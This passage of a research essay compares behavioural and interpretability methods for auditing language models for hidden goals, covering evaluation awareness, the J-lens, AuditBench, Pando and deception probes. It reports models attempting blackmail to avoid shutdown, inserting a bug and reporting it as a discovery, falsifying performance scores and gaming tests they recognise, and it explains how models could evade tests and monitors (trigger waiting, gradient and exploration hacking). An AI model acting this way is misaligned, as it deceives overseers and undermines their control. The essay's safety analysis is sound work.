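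There is a partial way round it. Hubinger distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. If a model can't design a weapon even after people have trained it to, then the untested prompts matter much less, because a prompt is unlikely to bring out an ability that training couldn't. He goes through four kinds of evaluation and asks what a tester has to assume before trusting each one:

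| Evaluation | What the tester does | What she has to assume | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural test | Gives the model tasks without further training | The model isn't gaming the test | Ability or tendency |
| Test after reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for succeeding at the task, then measures its success | The model doesn't avoid succeeding during training | Mostly ability |
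| Test after fine-tuning on examples | Trains the model on examples from the same pool as the test questions | The model can't interfere with its own training | Ability |
| Understanding-based evaluation | Checks how well the developer understands the model | Hubinger writes "???" | Tendency, if someone can make it work |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, so a model could keep an ability hidden by never using it, leaving nothing to reward. This is called exploration hacking. Fine-tuning on examples avoids it because the examples already contain the right answers. A model would have to resist fine-tuning by anticipating how training would change it and arranging its own computation so that the change failed. Hubinger calls this gradient hacking, and thinks it is hard enough that we can probably trust tests that use this kind of fine-tuning until models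 are well beyond human ability.

Neither kind of test that involves training the model shows what it would do by default, because the tester has just trained it to do what is being tested. In 2023 Hubinger thought this was tolerable because most models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Since then, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems, so that reason is now less reassuring.

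The first premise also counts against most white-box methods. A researcher who has read a model's activations on 10,000 prompts hasn't read them on any others. The detailed mechanistic account that Casper and colleagues hope for might avoid this problem, but nobody has one. Without it, internal readings have an advantage over behavioural tests only if a dangerous tendency is detectable inside the model on prompts where the model behaves well.

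### Recognising the test

Hubinger thinks it is easier for a model to recognise tests than for testers to disguise them. He borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well until someone shows it the two primes. It can check them with a single multiplication, but testers can't test how it would respond because they don't know the primes. More generally, a model could wait for anything that is easy to verify and hard to fake, and treat everything before that as a test.

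A model this cautious would also behave well in nearly all its ordinary use, so people would get a great deal of honest work from it. It would be dangerous only if it met a situation where misbehaving once was enough to cause serious harm. Testers are much more likely to catch everyday faults, such as flattery or cheating on coding tasks.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. To find out whether this awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to suppress it while keeping the rest of the test the same.

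Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which translates activations into words. For each layer, they measured how a slight change in the activations changes the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. To read an activation vector *h*, they compute

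lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation disposes the model to write, now or later, on average across many contexts. They needn't appear in the reply at all.

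In the test, the model works as an email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair, and then that the same executive plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers chose 28 tokens like these last two, removed their directions from the activations in the layers where the lens gives coherent readings, and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

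Without the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. With the intervention, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7% (13 of 180). In most of the other runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its good behaviour therefore mostly didn't depend on suspecting a test, but the result without the intervention made it look safer than it was.

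Anthropic invited outsiders to comment on the work, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he suggests a "boring" explanation. Removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and a model that doesn't write that it is in a test is more likely to carry on as if it weren't. He still expects a real effect, because the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail even when it didn't mention tests. There were about 52 such runs among the 180 unmodified ones. If the wording were the whole explanation, about four of them should have ended in blackmail, but none did. This favours the explanation that the model recognised the test without writing so, though four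 expected cases are too few to be strong evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work also found that evaluation awareness holds back misaligned actions. The second premise therefore has decent support as a claim about what can happen. How much a typical safety test overstates a model's good behaviour is much less clear, and probably varies a lot between tests.

### How much a pass is worth

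The third premise is that good behaviour fits both kinds of model. This is too weak to be useful as it stands, because nearly any evidence fits more than one explanation to some degree. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other.

Take a company that is about to release a model, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden goal. A model with a hidden goal usually recognises the company's tests and passes them 95% of the time. A safe model passes 99% of the time, because it occasionally fails by accident. All these numbers are invented. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

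P(hidden goal, given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

The company has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that it skips the tests and uses a detector that reads activations. The detector raises an alarm for 80% of models with a hidden goal and, by mistake, for 5% of safe ones. If it stays silent,

P(hidden goal, given silence) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

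The risk has fallen by about three-quarters. An alarm would raise the probability of a hidden goal to 64%, so more than a third of alarms would be false. Running the tests as well as the detector lowers the 2.3% only to about 2.2%, assuming their errors are independent.

An unsafe model is 0.96 times as likely as a safe one to pass the tests, but only 0.21 times as likely not to trigger the detector. The detector provides stronger evidence in this calculation only because of that difference, and not because its evidence is internal. A behavioural test that only one in five unsafe models could pass would be as good as the detector. The third premise therefore depends on the second, because passes are nearly worthless only if unsafe models recognise nearly every test.

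The detector's 80% hit rate is just as open to question. Measuring it requires models that are known to have hidden goals. Nobody has a collection of such models from ordinary training, so researchers use model organisms, whose goals they planted themselves. There are several reasons to think that a detector will do worse on hidden goals that nobody planted.

The flaw may be unusually easy to see in a model organism. Nanda points out that the narrow fine-tuning used to create one tends to disturb the model's internals, for example by keeping representations of the fine-tuning subject active all the time. A goal that developed gradually over a long training run could be much harder to see. The researchers also know what they planted, so they can find traces of it more easily because they know which words to look for. A goal that the model has acted on many thousands of times may also have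 become so automatic that it no longer passes through the representations the tool can read.

Developers can also make a good detector unreliable if they keep changing the training and trying again until it stops flagging the model. Some of these changes will remove the hidden goal, but others will only hide it from the detector. The more often developers repeat this, the more likely it is that a model the detector doesn't flag still has a hidden goal.

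If the detector catches only 20% of real hidden goals rather than 80%, a negative result lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 8.6%, which is hardly better than the behavioural tests. If it catches only 5%, the same as its false alarm rate, a negative result leaves the probability at 10%.

### Whether anyone can read the difference

In May 2025, Nanda explained why he no longer thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubted that any existing line of research, black-box or white-box, would produce such safeguards for a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human).

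Nanda thinks people apply a double standard when they recognise that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour but assume that internal methods have no equally deep problems. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth against which to measure how much. Models seem to contain some tidy mechanisms along with many half-learned rules of thumb and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception is among the tidy mechanisms, but he can't be sure. Above all, it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. A researcher who understands 99% of a model and has found no sign of deception can't rule out that it is in the remaining 1%. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools miss the deception.

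Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". Nanda hasn't given up on the field, but wants to use it as one of several layers of defence, each worth having if it catches some of what the others miss.

The best reply to him is that a model can fake its words much more easily than its activations. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked a model to copy out a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and repeated this with 40 different concepts. The model copied the sentence perfectly every time. But in nearly every trial, the forbidden concept was among the top five words on the lens at some point. In 82% of trials, so was "damn". (The researchers tentatively read this as the model noticing its own failure, though it could just be a reaction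 to the instruction.)

With differently worded prompts, the model did suppress some concepts, so a model that tries can sometimes hide concepts from the lens. Training could also teach a model to suppress concepts that it can't suppress on request. Still, deception is harder for a model that has to control its activations as well as its words, and Nanda would probably agree. His argument defeats the fourth premise if "read" means reading well enough to certify that a model is safe, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that reading a model's internals can change the odds of catching deception.

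Hendrycks and Hiscott make a broader case against mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, and the danger often lies in those cases.

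Critics of interpretability also think researchers have had enough time to show that its methods work. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly decided a classifier's answer, hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried another set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla handled one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

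Auditors, however, don't need an explanation of the whole model. They want to know whether it is concealing a goal, and the answer could be short even if the model is very complicated. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to accept this. Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. This is white-box work by any definition, so they reject the attempt to recover a model's algorithms but accept at least the part of the fourth premise that an auditor needs. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations may not do so in unusual ones.

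### What internal readings had found by 2026

Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 paper, published more than a year after both critiques, is a good test of them. They tried the J-lens on two model organisms. One believes that the reward models used in its training (models that score replies) have odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, and it tries to satisfy these preferences without telling the user. They looked for the words "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 on the lens at the start of each reply. Both words appeared consistently, even on questions that gave the model nothing to hide, such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older tool that applies *W* to the activations directly.

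To do better than behavioural tests on untested situations, white-box research needs to find internal traces of a behaviour on prompts that don't elicit it. Here, the trace was present even when the model was given a sum. A behavioural tester would have had to ask the right questions, such as one about recipes, and then wonder why the answer included chocolate.

The other organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which made it misbehave more broadly. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began its reply, and almost none of these in a clean version of the model. In one case the user had only asked for a program to check credit card numbers. Later safety training made the model behave well in chat but not in longer coding jobs, and it weakened the signal without removing it. The lens showed nothing on requests unrelated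 to coding, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed the problem, just as a behavioural tester would.

Nanda is "very impressed" by the first organism because finding its hidden goal had taken many researchers a while. He is less impressed by the second because he suspects this sort of broad misalignment is fairly easy to detect.

The readings from ordinary models are probably more relevant, because nobody had planted anything in them. In one audit, an AI agent acting as the tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude left them out of its answer and described invented progress in interpretability instead. The reason isn't clear from the transcript alone. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while Claude was reading the results, which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection,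 an attempt to slip a model instructions or false information through outside text.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model couldn't find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything that sounded deceptive. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of the system it was supposed to improve, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false figures.

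A reader of the full transcript would have caught some of this misconduct anyway, since the model edited the file. The lens adds a reason to think that the model was not simply confused, which matters to a developer deciding whether to fix a bug or worry about the model's intentions.

Nanda considers the lens better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. He expects many false positives, and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it works poorly for concepts like "reward hacking", because "reward" alone can mean many things. It also covers only a small part of what goes on in a model. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the paper, say this part accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activations. Anthropic reports that Claude still wrote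 fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers kept it from using this part. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might likewise not show up on the lens.

So Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. Nanda and two students have repeated the paper's core findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, whereas some of the field's earlier exciting results have not been repeated. But these results are only months old, and nobody has measured how often the lens gives false alarms across the range of conversations an auditor would care about. A tool that offers good guesses about strange behaviour also falls far short of Amodei's scan. He wrote in 2025 that he would bet on having a reliable one within five to ten years, well after Anthropic's 2027 goal.

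### Getting by without looking inside

People who doubt this argument can accept that a single behavioural test may be untrustworthy and still say that many different tests, careful training and strong safeguards around the model are enough for any system short of superintelligence.

Using a variety of tests helps more than one might expect. Suppose the company replaces its old tests with five new ones, and a model with a hidden goal passes each of them 70% of the time, while a safe model passes each 99% of the time. If the results are independent, passing all five lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 1.9%, which is slightly better than the silent detector. Testers have many methods to choose from. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate and look for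 contradictions. They can also train a copy to be more forthcoming and ask it about itself, or monitor the chain of thought.

But the results won't be independent if one skill, such as recognising tests, lets an unsafe model pass all five. In the worst case, any unsafe model that passes the first test also passes the rest. If the same is true of safe models, five passes are no stronger evidence of safety than one, and the risk is still 7.3%. Anyone who relies on varied tests is assuming that the tests miss unsafe models for different reasons.

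Preventing deception from developing during training may well be easier than detecting it later, because the developer never has to outwit a model that is trying not to be caught, as an auditor might. Hubinger takes this idea seriously. But the developer still has to find out whether the prevention worked, which requires the same tests.

The safeguards that control researchers study require less trust in the model than either. Developers limit what the model can do by restricting its permissions, having other models check its work or requiring a person's approval for dangerous steps. They don't need to know the model's goals if the safeguards prevent it from achieving harmful ones. This assumes that the model can't get around the safeguards, which the agents' break-ins and the holes in OpenAI's monitoring give reasons to doubt. Developers can repair such holes, but relying on repairs assumes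 that people can survive each failure and learn from it. That assumption seems reasonable for most of the harm that present systems could do, but poor for a model that behaves well until a single decisive moment.

Behavioural evidence also has a practical advantage. If a company's safety team wants to delay a profitable release, a transcript in which the model blackmails someone will probably persuade the board more readily than a list of words from its middle layers. The most convincing evidence from the blackmail experiment is arguably behavioural. The researchers changed the model's internals, which produced 13 transcripts that anyone can read.

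These methods are meant for systems short of superintelligence, so their users have to know when a model is becoming too capable for them. They can use Hubinger's capability tests, in which the model is first fine-tuned on examples of a task. Those tests work only for tasks that people can demonstrate, because someone has to supply the examples. For tasks that no person can do, testers have to use reinforcement learning, which makes exploration hacking possible.

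## Experiments that compare the two kinds of method

Researchers can easily test part of the argument for looking inside models by planting a flaw in a model, giving auditors different tools and counting how many find it. Several groups have done this since 2025, and black-box tools have done better than the argument implies. But the results vary widely, partly because researchers plant flaws in different ways.

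### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose there are 100 models, each with a different flaw. An auditor who can only chat with them finds 50 of the flaws, and a second auditor who also sees which sparse autoencoder features are active finds 70. The list of active features may have helped her by suggesting what to ask about, and she might have got such suggestions without the internals. To test this, a third auditor gets the same time and the same number of queries, no internals, and a language model that suggests questions. If he finds 68 flaws, access to the internals added only 2, which could easily be luck.

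*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem it calls the elicitation confounder. If prompting alone could have revealed the flaw, a white-box tool may have helped only by leading the auditor to better questions, so the gain doesn't necessarily show that the activations held information the outputs lacked.

They also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Say an auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer *Y* to a new input *X*. She has a record *D* of earlier queries and answers, an explanation *V* from the model, and the output *W* of a white-box tool. If Acc\* is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

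Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. Its unit here is the nat, and a yes-or-no answer contains at most about 0.69 nats. A tool that supplies 0.02 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 points, and a tool that supplies nothing new can't raise it at all.

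This limit applies to a perfect predictor, and no auditor is perfect. A real auditor can benefit from a tool that adds no information, much as a chess player can benefit from a hint to look at the left side of the board, even though the whole board is visible. But if a white-box tool helps her in this way, her success is poor evidence that she needed white-box access, because a black-box hint might have worked as well.

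### Games with a planted secret

The best-known comparison is an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting the systems that scored it, then had four teams with different levels of access look for that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This is encouraging for auditing in general but weak evidence about any particular tool. With one model and four teams, skill and luck could matter as much as access, and the game can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. In a later game run by the UK AI Security Institute, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

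Researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like when the auditor is a small language model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used such auditors on three kinds of model, each of which had learned to use a secret and deny having it. The first kind plays a word game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it. The second has learned the user's gender and lets this shape its advice. The third receives an instruction in Base64, which makes text look like random characters, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The researchers give the auditor a transcript and the output of one tool, tell it what sort of secret to look for, and ask it to guess the secret.

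Prefilling was the most effective black-box method. The auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model finishes the sentence. A related method has the model write the user's next message. Secrecy training teaches the model what to conceal when it speaks as the assistant, and it may not conceal the same things when it writes as the user. On questions that asked for the secret directly, these methods let the auditor guess the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also helped, but less. They were sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words.

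The word game is harder to score. According to the abstract, white-box tools do best on it. But according to a footnote, the models in an earlier draft were trained without unrelated chat mixed into the data. Their activations were biased towards the secret word whatever the topic, which made white-box tools "unrealistically effective". After retraining, no tool did well on direct questions about the word. The black-box attacks did noticeably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language, since training had mainly suppressed the English word.

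Cywiński and colleagues have a good explanation for why the white-box tools did poorly. A model can refuse to name its secret word without representing it, so there is often nothing in the activations to find. When the auditor asked for hints instead, the model had to use the word and white-box tools generally helped, which suggests that white-box auditing also depends on the auditor's choice of prompt.

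The comparison also depends on which methods count as black-box. Cywiński and colleagues include any method that only inputs tokens and samples output tokens, so they count prefilling, where the tester writes part of the model's side of the conversation. But ordinary chat customers can't do this, and a developer who disables prefilling removes the best black-box tool in the study.

### AuditBench

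Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection of flawed models and didn't tell the auditor what kind of flaw to expect. The models are versions of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and cover 14 behaviours. Some of these are obvious, such as flattering the user, while others appear only in special circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another inserts messages about AI welfare into its output when it believes it is writing training data.

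They planted each behaviour in two ways. The first trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore used automated attacks to draw out confessions, and had another language model rewrite these as innocent replies. They trained one set of models only to imitate the innocent replies. They trained the other set with a method called KTO, which also trains the model away from the original confessions, and this set confessed less than the first. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models.

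The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and write its system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation). In most conditions it also has one extra tool. After it has written 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs on every model. These are some of the overall success rates:

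| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing as the user, or text completion | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Writing as the user, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
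| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any chat. The helper model writes many different prompts for a tool, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper model, the same three tools didn't help, because the agent used them poorly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway.

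Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the agent "performs best with black-box tools". This is true on average, but results varied widely between kinds of model. On document-trained models, text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own bad behaviour will readily write another when given the opening. The white-box tools also did best on document-trained models, as long as these had only learned to imitate innocent replies. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

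Models trained on conversations and then with KTO were much harder to audit. The agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. If models with natural flaws are more like these, AuditBench shows that neither black-box nor white-box tools work very well.

One behaviour is an example of the elicitation confounder. A model sounds sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the document-trained version that had learned to imitate innocent replies, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had picked out features related to AI governance, so the agent started asking about AI policy. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling by a helper model, and in 15 of 16 with text completion,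 neither of which uses the model's internals. With an activation oracle, which describes activations in words, it found the behaviour in 14.

Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to suspect the behaviour. With a helper model, this method found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models that had learned to imitate innocent replies.

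A tool can also produce the right information without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made the audit worse, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

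The comparison somewhat favoured the black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle worked from 50 generic prompts, while the helper models could write new prompts based on a hint from the agent. The helper's output also didn't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit. Some of the black-box tools' advantage may therefore come from new, targeted prompts, and a white-box tool with its own helper might close part of the gap.

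### Pando

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to control the elicitation confounder by setting in advance how much the auditor can learn from asking. Each model reads ten facts, for example about a car someone might buy, and answers yes or no according to a hidden rule. The rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. In another scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

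They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. A third learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned only to answer, and the rest learned to give a confident but false explanation that cites facts the rule doesn't use.

The auditor sees ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for the same ten. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers they predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

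| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients here measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if its representation of a fact changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, scores how much each fact contributes to the answer. Circuit tracing is meant to map the chain of features that leads from the input to the answer.

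The middle column resembles the invented example with 100 models. Relevance patching scores 6.4 points higher than no tool, but 2.4 points lower than asking the model for its reasons. When the explanations are false, the auditor does slightly worse by asking than by not asking, and relevance patching leads by 3.7 points. The auditor could check each false explanation against ten real answers, but it still put the irrelevant facts into its rule more often than chance would predict.

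White-box access therefore beat the best black-box method only when the model's explanations were missing or false, and only with gradient-based tools. The logit lens, the autoencoder and circuit tracing made little difference in any column, except that circuit tracing seems to have made results somewhat worse in the middle one.

Even the gains from gradients look smaller beside another black-box baseline, a simple program that collects decision trees consistent with the ten examples and has them vote. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, the best white-box tool on these models. The program has an unfair advantage, though, because it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know what form the rule takes.

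Prediction accuracy somewhat understates what gradients reveal, because a correct prediction also requires the right thresholds. Zhong and colleagues separately scored whether the auditor had named the right facts. Without explanations, relevance patching raised this score (F1, which penalises both missing and extra facts) from 61.6 to 78.4. It still helped the auditor name the right facts on the hardest rules, which use four facts, but every method predicted only 57% to 61% of answers correctly on these rules, little better than a coin toss. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points.

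To explain why gradients worked when the other tools didn't, Zhong and colleagues measured what accounted for the variation in the scores each tool gave to each fact. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation came from which fact it was, and only about 2% from whether the rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Roughly speaking, gradients detect whether the answer depends on a fact such as horsepower, while the lens detects that the model is reading about horsepower, which is already clear from the prompt.

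They also set an AI agent to improve the auditor. The agent tried 78 variants in about a day, for roughly $600, and gained only one or two more points. Either gradients already extract most of the useful information, or finding more requires a new kind of tool.

Pando uses artificial rules and small models, and its auditor can't choose what to ask. Zhong and colleagues think these limits make the failures more worrying, because tools that do poorly on an easy problem are unlikely to solve a hard one. Their argument is reasonable if the models otherwise work normally, but another group of researchers later had reason to doubt that they do.

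### Probes against monitors that read text

Probes are better suited to monitoring than to auditing, because a monitor's developers already know what kind of misbehaviour they want to catch, whereas an auditor has to work out what is wrong with the model.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests such as concealed insider trading, though they still thought it fell short of a robust defence. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive reply a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The probe's high scores don't establish how much reading the activations adds, because a monitor that only reads the text may catch the same lies.

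Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes directly with such monitors. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false, and trained several kinds of probe on them. Then they tested the probes on AI agents that had been instructed to do an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They inserted the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and compared the probe's readings.

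The best probes scored 98.7% AUROC on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, while the best text monitors scored 97.7% and 97.6%. These gains are a point or less, but the text monitors' scores left little room for improvement. On the first set, the best probe made a little over half as many ranking errors as the best text monitor. A probe also costs far less to run than a large language model that rereads the transcript at every step, so a developer can afford to use it everywhere. The probe's lead would be larger if the two methods were compared at equal spending.

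The text monitors were at a disadvantage, though, because they saw the agent's actions but not its chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld it because they expect future models' reasoning to become less useful to monitors. The comparison therefore does not show whether probes beat a monitor that reads the raw reasoning, which a developer would want to know when that reasoning is available and informative. The chart comparing probes and monitors on the first set of tasks also omits some of the strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, because they refused too many of the requests.

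Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest with 19 teams, tested black-box and white-box lie detectors on the same lies. In the black-box track, teams could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a small, trusted language model as a judge. The white-box track also gave them access to the suspect model's internals. The organisers' own text-reading judge averaged 0.758 AUROC, compared with 0.644 for their best white-box probe.

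EleutherAI raised these averages to 0.926 for black-box and 0.945 for white-box detection. The team that overtook it on the last day scored roughly 0.95 and 0.97, a similar gap. Not all of this small gain came from reading activations. EleutherAI's white-box detector combined its black-box method with the suspect's probability of answering, when it reread the conversation, that its reply was honest. An auditor with grey-box access could do the same. EleutherAI used its activation probe only on conversations that involved tools and contained no factual claims to check.

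The judge's task was fairly easy because many of the lies were false statements of fact. It mainly answered the question itself and compared its answer with the suspect's. EleutherAI admits that this may not really be lie detection, and that it would work less well when the suspect knows far more than the judge. All five linear probes that the team tested rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. These scores also come from validation data that the teams had been tuning their methods against for weeks, whereas the final ranking was to use hidden data.

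Some lies can't be detected from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and no text monitor could do better than guess. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It was trained only on other falsehoods, so it couldn't have memorised which model was which.

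This is the strongest result for white-box methods in any of these experiments. It fits the theorem in Pando, because the activations here contain information that the transcript lacks. But an earlier study by another group found probes ineffective in the same setting, so success evidently depends a lot on the probe and its training data. An auditor also wouldn't normally know which goal to ask about.

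### Why the results differ

Nearly all of these flaws were planted by a short course of fine-tuning, which can also change a model in unintended ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested 80 of the car-buying models from Pando for such side effects. In ordinary conversation the models scored 86% as well as the original Gemma, but they scored 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled Gemma's. One model wrote nothing when the researchers asked for its reasons, and an auditor might mistake that damage for secrecy.

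The researchers retrained the 80 models on the same hidden rules with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The damage may therefore partly explain why the logit lens failed in Pando. The evidence is only a correlation, but it weakens the claim that a tool that fails on Pando is bound to fail on harder problems.

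Wang, Bau and Wallace also made models with a more realistic flaw, a bias in medical reasoning. Some models favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Others choose aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor looked for the bias in 163 such models, using ordinary questions and one of three white-box tools: the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or steering towards honesty. All three tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it less successful at finding the age bias. The benefit of white-box tools thus depended on which bias was planted, even though the models had the same base model and similar training.

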